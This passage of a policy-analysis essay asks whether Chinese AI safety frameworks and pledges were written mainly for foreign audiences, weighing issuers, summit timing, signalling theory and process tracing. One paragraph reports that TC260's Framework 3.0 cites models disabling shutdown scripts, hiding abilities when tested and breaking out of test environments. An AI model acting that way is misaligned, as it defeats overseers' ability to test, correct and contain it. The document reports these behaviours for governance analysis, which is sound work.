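# Are Chinese AI safety documents aimed at foreign audiences?

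## Which documents are in question, and who issued them?

China began to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms, followed by rules on deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The officials behind these rules cared most about "content security", which meant keeping politically unwelcome material out of AI output, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

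Since October 2023, Chinese ministries, standards bodies, institutes and companies have also issued initiatives, frameworks, pledges and action plans on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. These documents impose no legal duties on AI companies. Most exist in English as well as Chinese, several came out at or near international summits, and they cover dangers that also worry researchers abroad, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. That combination raises the question of whether the issuers wrote mainly for foreign readers.

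### The issuers

Foreign ministry officials have presented much of China's AI policy abroad. Foreign minister Wang Yi announced a plan to help other countries build AI capacity at a United Nations summit in September 2024, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The ministry also published the text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, the earliest document in the series.

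The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds the real power over AI companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* calls it the country's top AI regulator. Under the 2023 rules a developer must register any public chatbot or image generator, pass a safety assessment and give the regulator access to the model before release. By the start of 2025, 302 systems had gone through this process.

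The regulator leaves the drafting of safety frameworks to a standards committee, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). TC260 is part of the Standardization Administration of China and prepared its latest framework under the regulator's guidance. Its papers have no legal force by themselves, but they can gain it. For example, the question bank used to test models for registration now follows the risks in a technical document on generative AI that TC260 published in February 2024.

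The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. It helps set standards, tests models and acts as secretariat for the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. So when AIIA presents a pledge as industry self-regulation, the ministry's think tank has usually organised it.

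The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is newer and its rank is harder to place. Its founders launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study or test the risks of advanced AI in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. It is a network and not an agency. Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) names eight founding institutions:

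- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under the industry ministry

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues still found the association's exact relationship to the government unclear. A month later Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning ministry), said publicly that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the first time an official had confirmed such support.

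Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds AI models and studies their risks. It wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, so Concordia AI is both a participant in these events and one of the main English-language sources on them.

### The documents

Twelve documents make up the record, four of them from 2026.

| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Addressees | Languages |
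|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Chinese government; foreign ministry published the text | None; diplomatic statement | All countries | Chinese and English |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | TC260 | Guidance, not a formal standard | Governments, international organisations, companies, researchers, civil groups, individuals | Chinese and English |
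| AI Safety Commitments ("2024 Commitments") | December 2024 | AIIA, with CAICT | Voluntary pledge | Signatory companies | Chinese and English |
| CnAISDA's Paris initiative | February 2025 | CnAISDA | None | Audience of a summit side event | English text quoted by Singer and colleagues |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary guideline | Developers of general-purpose models | Companion technical report in English |
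| China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework ("2025 Commitments Framework") | 26 July 2025 | CnAISDA members, led by CAICT | Voluntary pledge | Signatory companies | Chinese and English |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan ("Action Plan") | 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference | Non-binding | Parties worldwide | Chinese and English |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | TC260 | Guidance | AI developers, service providers, users | Chinese and English |
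| Risk analysis technical report, version 1.5 | 15 February 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | None; research report | Researchers and developers | English |
| Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 | 19 May 2026 | TC260 | Reference document | Developers, service providers, users | Chinese; state-linked news report in English |
| AI cooperation and development action plan | 17 July 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission and other departments | Government policy plan | Partner countries | Chinese; official summary in English |
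| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Not mandatory; a benchmark | Government departments, companies, industry bodies, users | Chinese and English |

Several of these documents stem from the Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 opened its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) by stating that the framework's purpose was to implement that initiative. The framework catalogues risks from the technology itself, such as unreliable output or poisoned training data, and risks from its use, which range from leaked office secrets to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The last risk listed is AI that copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The framework then sets out technical countermeasures, governance measures, and advice for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public.

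TC260 has since revised the framework every September for release during the national Cybersecurity Week. The national computer emergency response centre developed version 2.0 with research institutes and companies, according to an official news release cited in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025). For version 3.0, the committee brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data centre belonging to the regulator, according to an official notice carried by the state news agency (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

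Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, summed up the differences between the framework's versions in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Version 1.0 dealt with the inherent risks of the technology and its applications. Version 2.0 added indirect effects, such as those on employment, and a set of principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 turns to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and to "embodied" AI such as robots. Wen says the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products.

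TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows the change of emphasis. It has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. In a boxed passage, the committee cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The file has the Chinese text on its first 48 pages, followed by the English. For readers in China, the state broadcaster (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)) described a division of labour in which government departments improve rules and standards and companies build safety into every stage from design to retirement. An industry representative added that trade bodies could circulate case studies and draft their own standards.

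TC260's May 2026 guidelines are more limited. The World Internet Conference (2026) described them as a "principle-based and reference technical document" about keeping humans in charge of AI applications.

Different bodies issued the two action plans. The organisers of the World AI Conference, held each July in Shanghai, released the 2025 Action Plan under the conference's name, with 13 proposals for international collaboration. Concordia AI doubted its practical effect for that reason, and because no government body had publicly taken responsibility for implementing it. In 2026 the planning ministry and other departments issued a plan under their own names, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Safety governance is one of its eight actions. The others include data, computing power, open-source software, training and technical standards,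 according to a Chinese industry bulletin (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026)). The bulletin also reports the signing of the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is the most technical of the twelve. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross, and early-warning indicators, for dangers such as cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to 18 leading models, and version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) revised the assessment for newer systems.

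### What the companies promised

Only two of the documents carry company signatures. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each signatory makes six promises:

1. Appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines, take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models, and manage risk from development through deployment.
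2. Have experts "red-team" each model, meaning attack it to find weaknesses, before release or update. For large models, test general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
3. Protect training data against poisoning (deliberate corruption by an attacker), encrypt business data, and stop models from leaking trade secrets or private information.
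4. Monitor the hardware and software on which AI runs, carry out regular penetration tests, and prepare a response to incidents.
5. Disclose safety practices, and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may pose.
6. Advance research on frontier safety, assess the risks of new applications such as agents and embodied AI, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

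The first promise lets companies choose their own baselines. None of the promises sets a deadline, a penalty, or a level of danger at which a company must stop.

The 17 original signatories include most of China's major AI developers. Among them are Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud arm), and the younger model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The others are Ant, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 4Paradigm, the security firm 360, the state telecoms group China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, another state group.

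CAICT led the revision that CnAISDA released at its session of the 2025 World AI Conference. The site 安全内参 (2025) republished CAICT's notice with the full text in both languages. Commitments 1 to 5 changed only slightly, and only in the English. In Commitment 6, signatories now promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, but the references to agents, embodied AI and uncontrollable elements are gone. Concordia AI judged that the new version puts slightly more weight on frontier safety while leaving the risks undefined. It may be more accurate to say that the focus moved from the behavior of AI systems to their misuse by people. In the new Commitment 7, signatories promise to take part in international dialogues on AI safety, exchange experience and good practice, and help narrow the global divide in access to AI through public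 education and training.

It is not quite clear which companies back the revised text. Concordia AI interpreted a new CAICT and AIIA website as adding five firms (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) to the original 17, which would make 22. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported instead that some important companies, most notably DeepSeek, were missing from the second round.

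### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking AI researchers usually separate safety from security. Safety is about harm that a system causes through error, malfunction or loss of control. Security is about hostile actors, from hackers who steal a model to foreign states that threaten the nation. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so readers have to infer the meaning from context, which sometimes helps very little. The Chinese text of TC260's Framework 3.0 uses *anquan* for flaws in a model's training, defence against automated hacking, and the danger that foreign export controls will cut off China's supply of chips.

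Translators have been inconsistent in rendering *anquan* as "safety" or "security". TC260 calls its document a "Safety" framework in English, but China Daily (2024) described version 1.0 as a framework on "artificial intelligence security", and CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) also uses "security". The English title of the company pledge changed from "Safety" in 2024 to "Security and Safety" in 2025, while the Chinese title kept the single word *anquan*. When the Communist Party leadership called for AI oversight in July 2024, the official English version used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had used "security", as Concordia AI noticed. An English title containing "safety" is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese authors were thinking of runaway systems rather than hackers or forbidden content.

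### The Seoul Commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) are a foreign document, but they belong with the Chinese ones because Chinese companies signed them. Britain and South Korea secured them from 16 companies on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out the terms, which are also voluntary. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models and when severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. If it could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also promised accountable internal governance and openness about their methods, and were to set their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris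 in February 2025.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added more names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that day that the new names included Chinese firms, MiniMax among them. The other Chinese addition was 01.AI. All three companies had also signed China's 2024 Commitments, which Zhipu signed seven months after the Seoul text and the other two signed before joining it.

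## How could signalling be told apart from borrowing or independent development?

Signalling is about whom a document is meant to influence, whereas borrowing and independent development are about where its content came from. An issuer signals to foreign audiences when it releases or words a document mainly to influence what people outside China believe about the issuer. It borrows when it takes ideas or wording from a foreign model, and develops a document independently when it works from China's own earlier rules, research and policy aims.

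Knowing where a document's ideas came from does not tell us who it was written for. A standards committee might copy a British list of dangers because Chinese developers need one, and a diplomat might translate a purely Chinese doctrine for delegates at the United Nations. Borrowed and Chinese ideas can each be aimed at domestic or foreign readers, which gives four combinations, illustrated here with invented cases.

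| | Mainly for readers abroad | Mainly for use at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Content from foreign models** | A company pledge that repeats a foreign pledge so that foreign partners will recognise it | A test for dangerous abilities that a Chinese laboratory takes from a foreign institute and runs on its own models |
| **Content from China's own rules and research** | A long-held Chinese position on sovereignty, put into English for a summit | A registration rule that grows out of earlier rules on online content |

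Claims about a document's source are easily confused with claims about its audience. For instance, an AI Frontiers commentary on whether CnAISDA amounts to a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk" reported that the 2024 Commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul Commitments and that the association works mainly on engagement abroad. The similarity to the Seoul Commitments is evidence about source, and only the work abroad is evidence about audience.

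The word "mainly" matters too, because a document can be meant for readers both in China and abroad. CAICT could revise a pledge both because the industry ministry wants better risk management and because foreign visitors will be in Shanghai in July. The political scientist David Collier wrote in a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), a guide to weighing evidence in case studies, that rival explanations sometimes exclude each other but often do not.

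### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government has good reason to claim peaceful intentions whether or not it has them. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing if they are false. Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person cannot credibly convey private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff. The best-known remedy is a costly signal, an act whose consequences an insincere sender would be unwilling to accept.

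James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands, usually by making a public promise that voters or other audiences will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real cases do not always follow this logic, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle.

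Quek added two more mechanisms by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
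| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: a sender who follows through can earn the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low.

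On this scale, the 2024 Commitments bind their signatories only loosely. Signatories choose their own baselines and face no deadlines, so an outsider would have little chance of proving that one had broken a promise. The Seoul Commitments bind more tightly because outsiders can check whether a company published a safety framework by the agreed date.

Even a visible breach has few consequences unless somebody cares about it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, especially if the country seemed to gain. Other states can retaliate, but only if they expect to keep dealing with the promise-breaker. And a promise reassures rivals only if even an aggressive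 government would lose more by breaking it than it could hope to gain. By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer that ignores a foreign pledge may lose very little if neither its customers nor its regulator asked for the pledge.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) models crises in which a threatened state can do more than give in or refuse, such as mobilise troops or adopt policies that drain its rival's resources. A hostile statement may therefore provoke a damaging reaction, so it can change beliefs even though making it requires no sacrifice. But in highly adversarial settings, Trager noted in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, costless threats sometimes don't change the other side's beliefs. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in 1982 that cheap talk conveys more when speaker and listener want similar things. Chinese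 and foreign scientists who both fear an engineered pandemic have more in common, for example, than Chinese and American officials arguing over chip exports.

All of this helps a foreign reader decide whether to believe a document, but it is much less useful for working out who the document was written for. A document written for foreigners can still be sincere. CSET points out that a sender can tie its hands before a domestic audience as well as a foreign one, and that some signals are unintentional. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for dangerous abilities, it used staff time and computing power that it could not get back. This makes its concern about the risks more believable, but a laboratory with no interest in foreign opinion might have run the same tests.

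### Why similar texts need not be copies

Political scientists who study policy diffusion ask how one government's choices affect another's. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) quotes a common definition, that diffusion occurs when a country's policy decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Diffusion is a process, whereas convergence, the growing similarity of policies, is an outcome that can occur without countries influencing one another. In 1889, Francis Galton raised the problem of telling influence from independent development when he commented on a paper comparing marriage laws across societies. He objected that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, in which case the comparison counted copies as independent cases.

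In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) sorted the possibilities by what prompts a government to act. In "lesson-drawing", a government has a problem and adopts a solution from elsewhere. In "emulation", it wants to conform and copies a widely used model. Both count as borrowing. In "independent problem-solving", governments face the same problem and reach similar answers separately. "Transnational problem-solving", where countries develop a model together and then adopt it, falls between borrowing and independent development. If Chinese and foreign scientists worked out a danger threshold at a joint meeting, and a Chinese institute later adopted it, calling the threshold either "borrowed" or "independent" would be somewhat arbitrary.

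How much a resemblance proves depends partly on how specific it is. Gilardi describes the political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a principle, which is a loose guideline, and a model, which is one particular design. "Test AI systems before release" is a principle that any engineer might think of. A pledge with the same thresholds, exceptions and order of clauses as a foreign pledge would follow a model, and the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

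Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, ran into this difficulty when they compared 17 national and transnational public lists of governments' own AI systems. The lists shared a core of descriptive fields, but those that appeared at around the same time were not significantly more alike than others, and neighbouring countries' lists did not clearly cluster. Das and Guha argue that similar lists can result from similar administrative problems, widely circulating norms, or the limited vocabulary available for describing AI. Identifying how an idea spread requires evidence of a relationship, such as a shared template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or a record of what the policymakers decided.

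Shared vocabulary is especially weak evidence. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, found that all three had converged on words such as "safety", "risk" and "accountability" while their regulatory frameworks remained very different. The Chinese texts presented AI as a kind of social and technical infrastructure for the state to govern as a whole, while the EU texts presented it as something closer to a product that needs a certificate.

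### Adopting a structure without changing the practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a reason why practice might come to differ from pledges. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. If a structure gets in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps it on paper and carries on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. For instance, a company can appoint a head of AI safety without giving that person any say over when it releases a model.

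*Minimum Viable Ethics*, a 2024 study of AI ethics work inside technology companies, applied this idea to the industry. Commitments and official structures show outsiders that a company has adapted, even if nobody inside is responsible for turning principles into results. But decoupling need not be permanent, because employees sometimes have enough discretion to use a symbolic commitment as leverage and get the company to honour it.

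Decoupling is easy to mistake for foreign-audience signalling because both leave a gap between pledge and practice. They differ in whose approval the company wants. A company could have signed the 2024 Commitments to please the industry ministry, whose think tank backed them, and then done nothing, without considering foreign readers at all.

### What each explanation predicts

Audience and source each have two main answers, so the table has four columns.

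| Evidence | For foreign readers | For use at home | Borrowing | Independent development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Release follows the foreign calendar and moves if a summit moves | Release follows Chinese plans, rules and campaigns | The text appears after its foreign model | The main ideas appear in earlier Chinese sources |
| **Wording** | The English version has promises or terms that the Chinese lacks | The Chinese version has the detail that companies and officials need | Distinctive phrases, definitions or order match one foreign text | Distinctive phrases match older Chinese rules or papers |
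| **Publicity** | Heavy abroad, light at home | Notices, training and trade press at home | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| **Compliance** | Signatories take the steps that foreigners can see | Signatories take the steps that Chinese regulators check | No clear prediction | Companies already do much of what the text asks |
| **Later domestic rules** | None need follow | Parts of the text become standards or legal duties | Any later rules keep the foreign element | Later rules continue an older Chinese line |

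Several of these predictions overlap. A document meant for foreigners might be released at an international conference, but so might one meant for domestic companies, if those companies attend and the Chinese press covers the conference. An English translation may be a form of signalling, but a standards body may also translate its work for foreign firms that operate in China. A warning about AI-assisted bioweapons could be borrowed or developed independently, because capable models create that danger in any country.

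Poor compliance with a safety pledge is consistent with almost every explanation. An insincere signaller would ignore its pledge, but so would a company that signed to satisfy a ministry or one whose engineers were racing to release the next model. Nationality does not separate the cases cleanly either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper from November 2025, reported that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the safety framework they promised, and five of those eight were not Chinese. Good compliance is no easier to interpret, because a sincere signaller would keep its promises and would also want foreigners to notice.

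Later domestic rules look more useful. If a regulator makes a passage binding on Chinese companies, somebody in government evidently wanted it to have an effect in China. AI Frontiers made a similar argument when it said that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that China's leaders care about frontier risks. But later rules are mostly evidence of seriousness, because a government can write a document for a foreign audience at a summit, then find it useful and legislate from it two years later.

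### Grading the evidence

Process tracing is a method for drawing conclusions about a single case from particular pieces of evidence. Collier classifies tests based on this evidence by whether a hypothesis must pass them to survive and whether passing would be enough to confirm it.

A *hoop test* is one that a hypothesis must pass. The claim that TC260 wrote its Framework 3.0 mainly for foreigners would be hard to sustain if the committee had published it only in Chinese and told nobody abroad. The file includes an English text, so the claim passes. This does not confirm it, because agencies also translate documents that they wrote for domestic use. For a claim of borrowing, the hoop test is whether the foreign source was available before the Chinese authors finished.

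A *smoking gun* is a finding that would nearly prove a hypothesis, though its absence would not refute it. For signalling, this might be an internal instruction to add a paragraph on runaway AI before foreign delegates arrive. For borrowing, strong evidence would include an odd phrase or mistake carried over from a particular foreign text, or a footnote acknowledging that text. A Chinese draft dated before the foreign text existed would almost rule out borrowing for the passages it contained.

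Most of the evidence in practice is weaker. Collier calls it a *straw in the wind*, meaning that it makes a hypothesis only slightly more or less plausible. The running example is "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes from its stable. The guard dog stayed quiet, which hints that it knew the intruder, but dogs often stay quiet anyway. The stable boy's supper was drugged, and because the meal came from the trainer's own household, this is a smoking gun for the idea that the plot began there. A *doubly decisive* test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others, but social scientists rarely find one.

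Collier warns against using these grades rigidly. The same fact can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what the investigator already knows. For example, a pledge released three days before a summit looks like quite strong evidence of signalling, but it would look weaker if the same body had released one in that week every year for a decade.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. It works from a starting estimate, called the prior, and from how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. In its simplest form:

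odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under one hypothesis ÷ chance under the other)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In this example, an imaginary Chinese safety document is meant either mainly for foreign readers or mainly for use at home. An analyst first gives the foreign-reader hypothesis a 40% chance, which makes the odds 40 to 60. All the numbers are invented, and each row of the table starts again from 40%.

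| Finding | Chance if for foreign readers | Chance if for use at home | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it is for foreign readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text lists loss of control over AI as a risk | 70% | 70% | 1 | 40% |
| Release falls in the week of an international summit | 60% | 30% | 2 | 57% |
| The English text has a major promise that the Chinese lacks | 20% | 2% | 10 | 87% |
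| The English text has no such promise | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 35% |

The warning about loss of control is consistent with signalling but is not evidence for it, because it is quite likely under the foreign-reader hypothesis and just as likely under the alternative. The odds therefore stay at 40 to 60, even though the warning is what a foreign reader might notice first.

Finding a promise in the English version of a document that is missing from the Chinese version raises the estimated probability that the document was aimed at foreigners from 40% to 87%. Finding no such promise lowers the estimate only to 35%, because even a document aimed at foreigners would usually lack one.

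Evidence can also bear on only one of the two questions. Suppose the summit date is 45% likely whether the content came from abroad or from earlier Chinese work. The date then raises the probability of a foreign audience from 40% to 57% but doesn't change the probability of borrowing.

It is a common mistake to count findings that share a cause as independent evidence. If the analyst treated the English translation as a second clue, also with a ratio of 2, the estimate would rise from 57% to 73%. But if every document released at a summit gets translated, the translation adds no evidence beyond the date, and the estimate should stay at 57%. Press coverage abroad may also result from the decision to launch at a summit, so it would be wrong to count that at its full ratio too.

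Real cases have no agreed numbers, and honest analysts could disagree about the prior alone. One who expects Beijing to care mostly about its image would start far above 40%. The arithmetic is still useful because each analyst has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong.

### Why intentions are hard to observe

The best evidence of a document's intended audience would be its early drafts, meeting minutes, comments from other departments and instructions from above, but outsiders cannot read these for the Chinese documents. If drafters had been told to impress foreign delegates, an analyst would be unlikely to see the instruction, so its absence from the public record is almost no evidence that it was never given.

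Officials' accounts of their own documents are not reliable evidence of where the ideas came from. Officials have reasons to claim domestic roots, because a safety framework that looks like a British or American import is harder to defend in a system that prizes self-reliance, and because it is prudent to credit the leadership's own initiatives. TC260 credited the Global AI Governance Initiative at the start of its first framework, but it would probably have done so whether its experts had worked from Chinese papers, foreign ones or both, so the credit does little to show which they used. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie study, raise the related possibility that Chinese authors put domestic labels on foreign ideas. When speaking to foreigners, officials may have the opposite incentive, to stress how much the two sides have in common.

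An issuer also probably has more than one intention. One CAICT engineer may want guidance that companies can use, while a colleague working on the same paragraph wants something to show visitors. Patell and Guest observe that a state's aims can change when new people take over or when the same people change their minds, which weakens any signal that depends on those aims staying the same. A framework may likewise serve a different purpose in its third year than in its first.

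Statements that run against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. For example, an official who credits a foreign framework in a speech to a Chinese audience gains little by doing so falsely.

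## Were the documents timed for international summits?

Release dates are easy to check, but it is hard to tell from them whether a document was timed for a summit. Summits bring together foreign officials, researchers and journalists, so an issuer who wants their attention has a reason to publish just before or during one. But there are now so many AI meetings that a document published at almost any time of year will be fairly close to one.

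The venue where a document was released is better evidence that it was timed for a summit than the release date is. A standards committee may happen to finish a paper two weeks before a summit, but it has to arrange to release the paper there.

| Date | Chinese release | International AI meeting | Chinese political or industry event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | | Belt and Road Forum, Beijing |
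| 1–2 November 2023 | | Bletchley Park, Britain | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | | Seoul | |
| From 4 July 2024 | | World AI Conference (WAIC), Shanghai | |
| 15–18 July 2024 | | | Third Plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee |
| 9 September 2024 | Governance Framework 1.0 | | Cybersecurity Week, Guangzhou |
| 20–21 November 2024 | | San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes | |
| 24 December 2024 | 2024 Commitments | | |
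| 10–11 February 2025 | CnAISDA's initiative (11 February) | Paris | |
| April 2025 | | | Politburo study session on AI |
| 26 July 2025 | 2025 Commitments Framework; Action Plan; Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework (same month) | WAIC, Shanghai | |
| 15 September 2025 | Governance Framework 2.0 | | Cybersecurity Week, Kunming |
| 3 February 2026 | | | AIIA plenary, Beijing |
| 15 February 2026 | Risk analysis technical report 1.5 | | |
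| From 16 February 2026 | | New Delhi | |
| 19 May 2026 | Ethics-Safety Guidelines | | |
| 17–20 July 2026 | AI cooperation and development action plan (17 July) | WAIC, Shanghai | |
| 14 September 2026 | Governance Framework 3.0 | | Cybersecurity Week |

### The Belt and Road Forum and Bletchley

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Several observers have linked the two. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, notes that the foreign ministry published the text "just days before" the summit. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that China often launches its own project shortly before joining an international one, because an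 idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if people can trace it to Chinese roots. If he is right, a summit can determine when a document comes out even when it is meant for a domestic audience.

The Belt and Road Forum better explains the date. Xi announced the Initiative in his speech at the forum's opening ceremony, according to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The forum gathers governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China Daily reported the Initiative alongside other science and technology plans from the same speech, such as holding a first Belt and Road conference on scientific exchange and increasing the number of joint laboratories to 100 within five years. In November 2022, Xi had already raised the idea of holding the forum, whereas Britain did not announce its summit until June 2023. The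 Initiative would almost certainly still have appeared in October if Britain had moved the Bletchley summit to December.

The venue is still good evidence that the Initiative was aimed at a foreign audience. Xi was speaking to foreign leaders, many of them from developing countries, rather than to the American and European officials who went to Bletchley.

Bletchley may also have influenced what Xi put in the speech. That October, the state-run newspaper Global Times cited experts who said Western countries were writing AI rules mostly to protect their own interests, and it presented the Initiative as a Chinese alternative. *China voices to lead global AI governance* (He, 2023), a People's Daily commentary, went up on a China Daily website on 2 November, the second day of the summit. It opens with the Belt and Road speech, and could have been a response to Bletchley or just another article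 in a campaign that was already two weeks old.

### The pledge of December 2024

The gap between the 2024 Commitments and the Paris summit is longer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates them to 24 December, 48 days before the summit. The AGORA database's entry for the China AI Industry Alliance text gives 1 December, 71 days before, although the first of the month may be a placeholder.

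CAICT and AIIA had some reason to want a pledge before the Paris summit. The companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had to publish their safety frameworks by then, and only one of them was Chinese. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. A domestic pledge would give those companies a commitment to cite. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, mentioned the pledge in Paris, in a talk on what Chinese industry was doing about AI safety.

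However, the end of 2024 was also a busy time for AI policy in China. CAICT published three reports that December, on AI development, governance and risk, according to Concordia AI's review of the year. Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* reported that the industry ministry held the first meeting of its new AI standards committee on 27 December. CAICT seems to publish a lot towards the end of the year anyway. Concordia AI noted that CAICT released another long AI safety report on 24 November 2025, when the next summit was 12 weeks away.

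CAICT's follow-up fits the domestic explanation better. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. The Paris summit had ended a month earlier. If CAICT had wanted results to show to foreign delegates, asking for them in January would have made more sense.

The date alone is weak evidence that anyone at CAICT had Paris in mind as well as the domestic work, though it is possible. A pledge issued on Christmas Eve was unlikely to get much attention from Western journalists.

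### The launch in Paris

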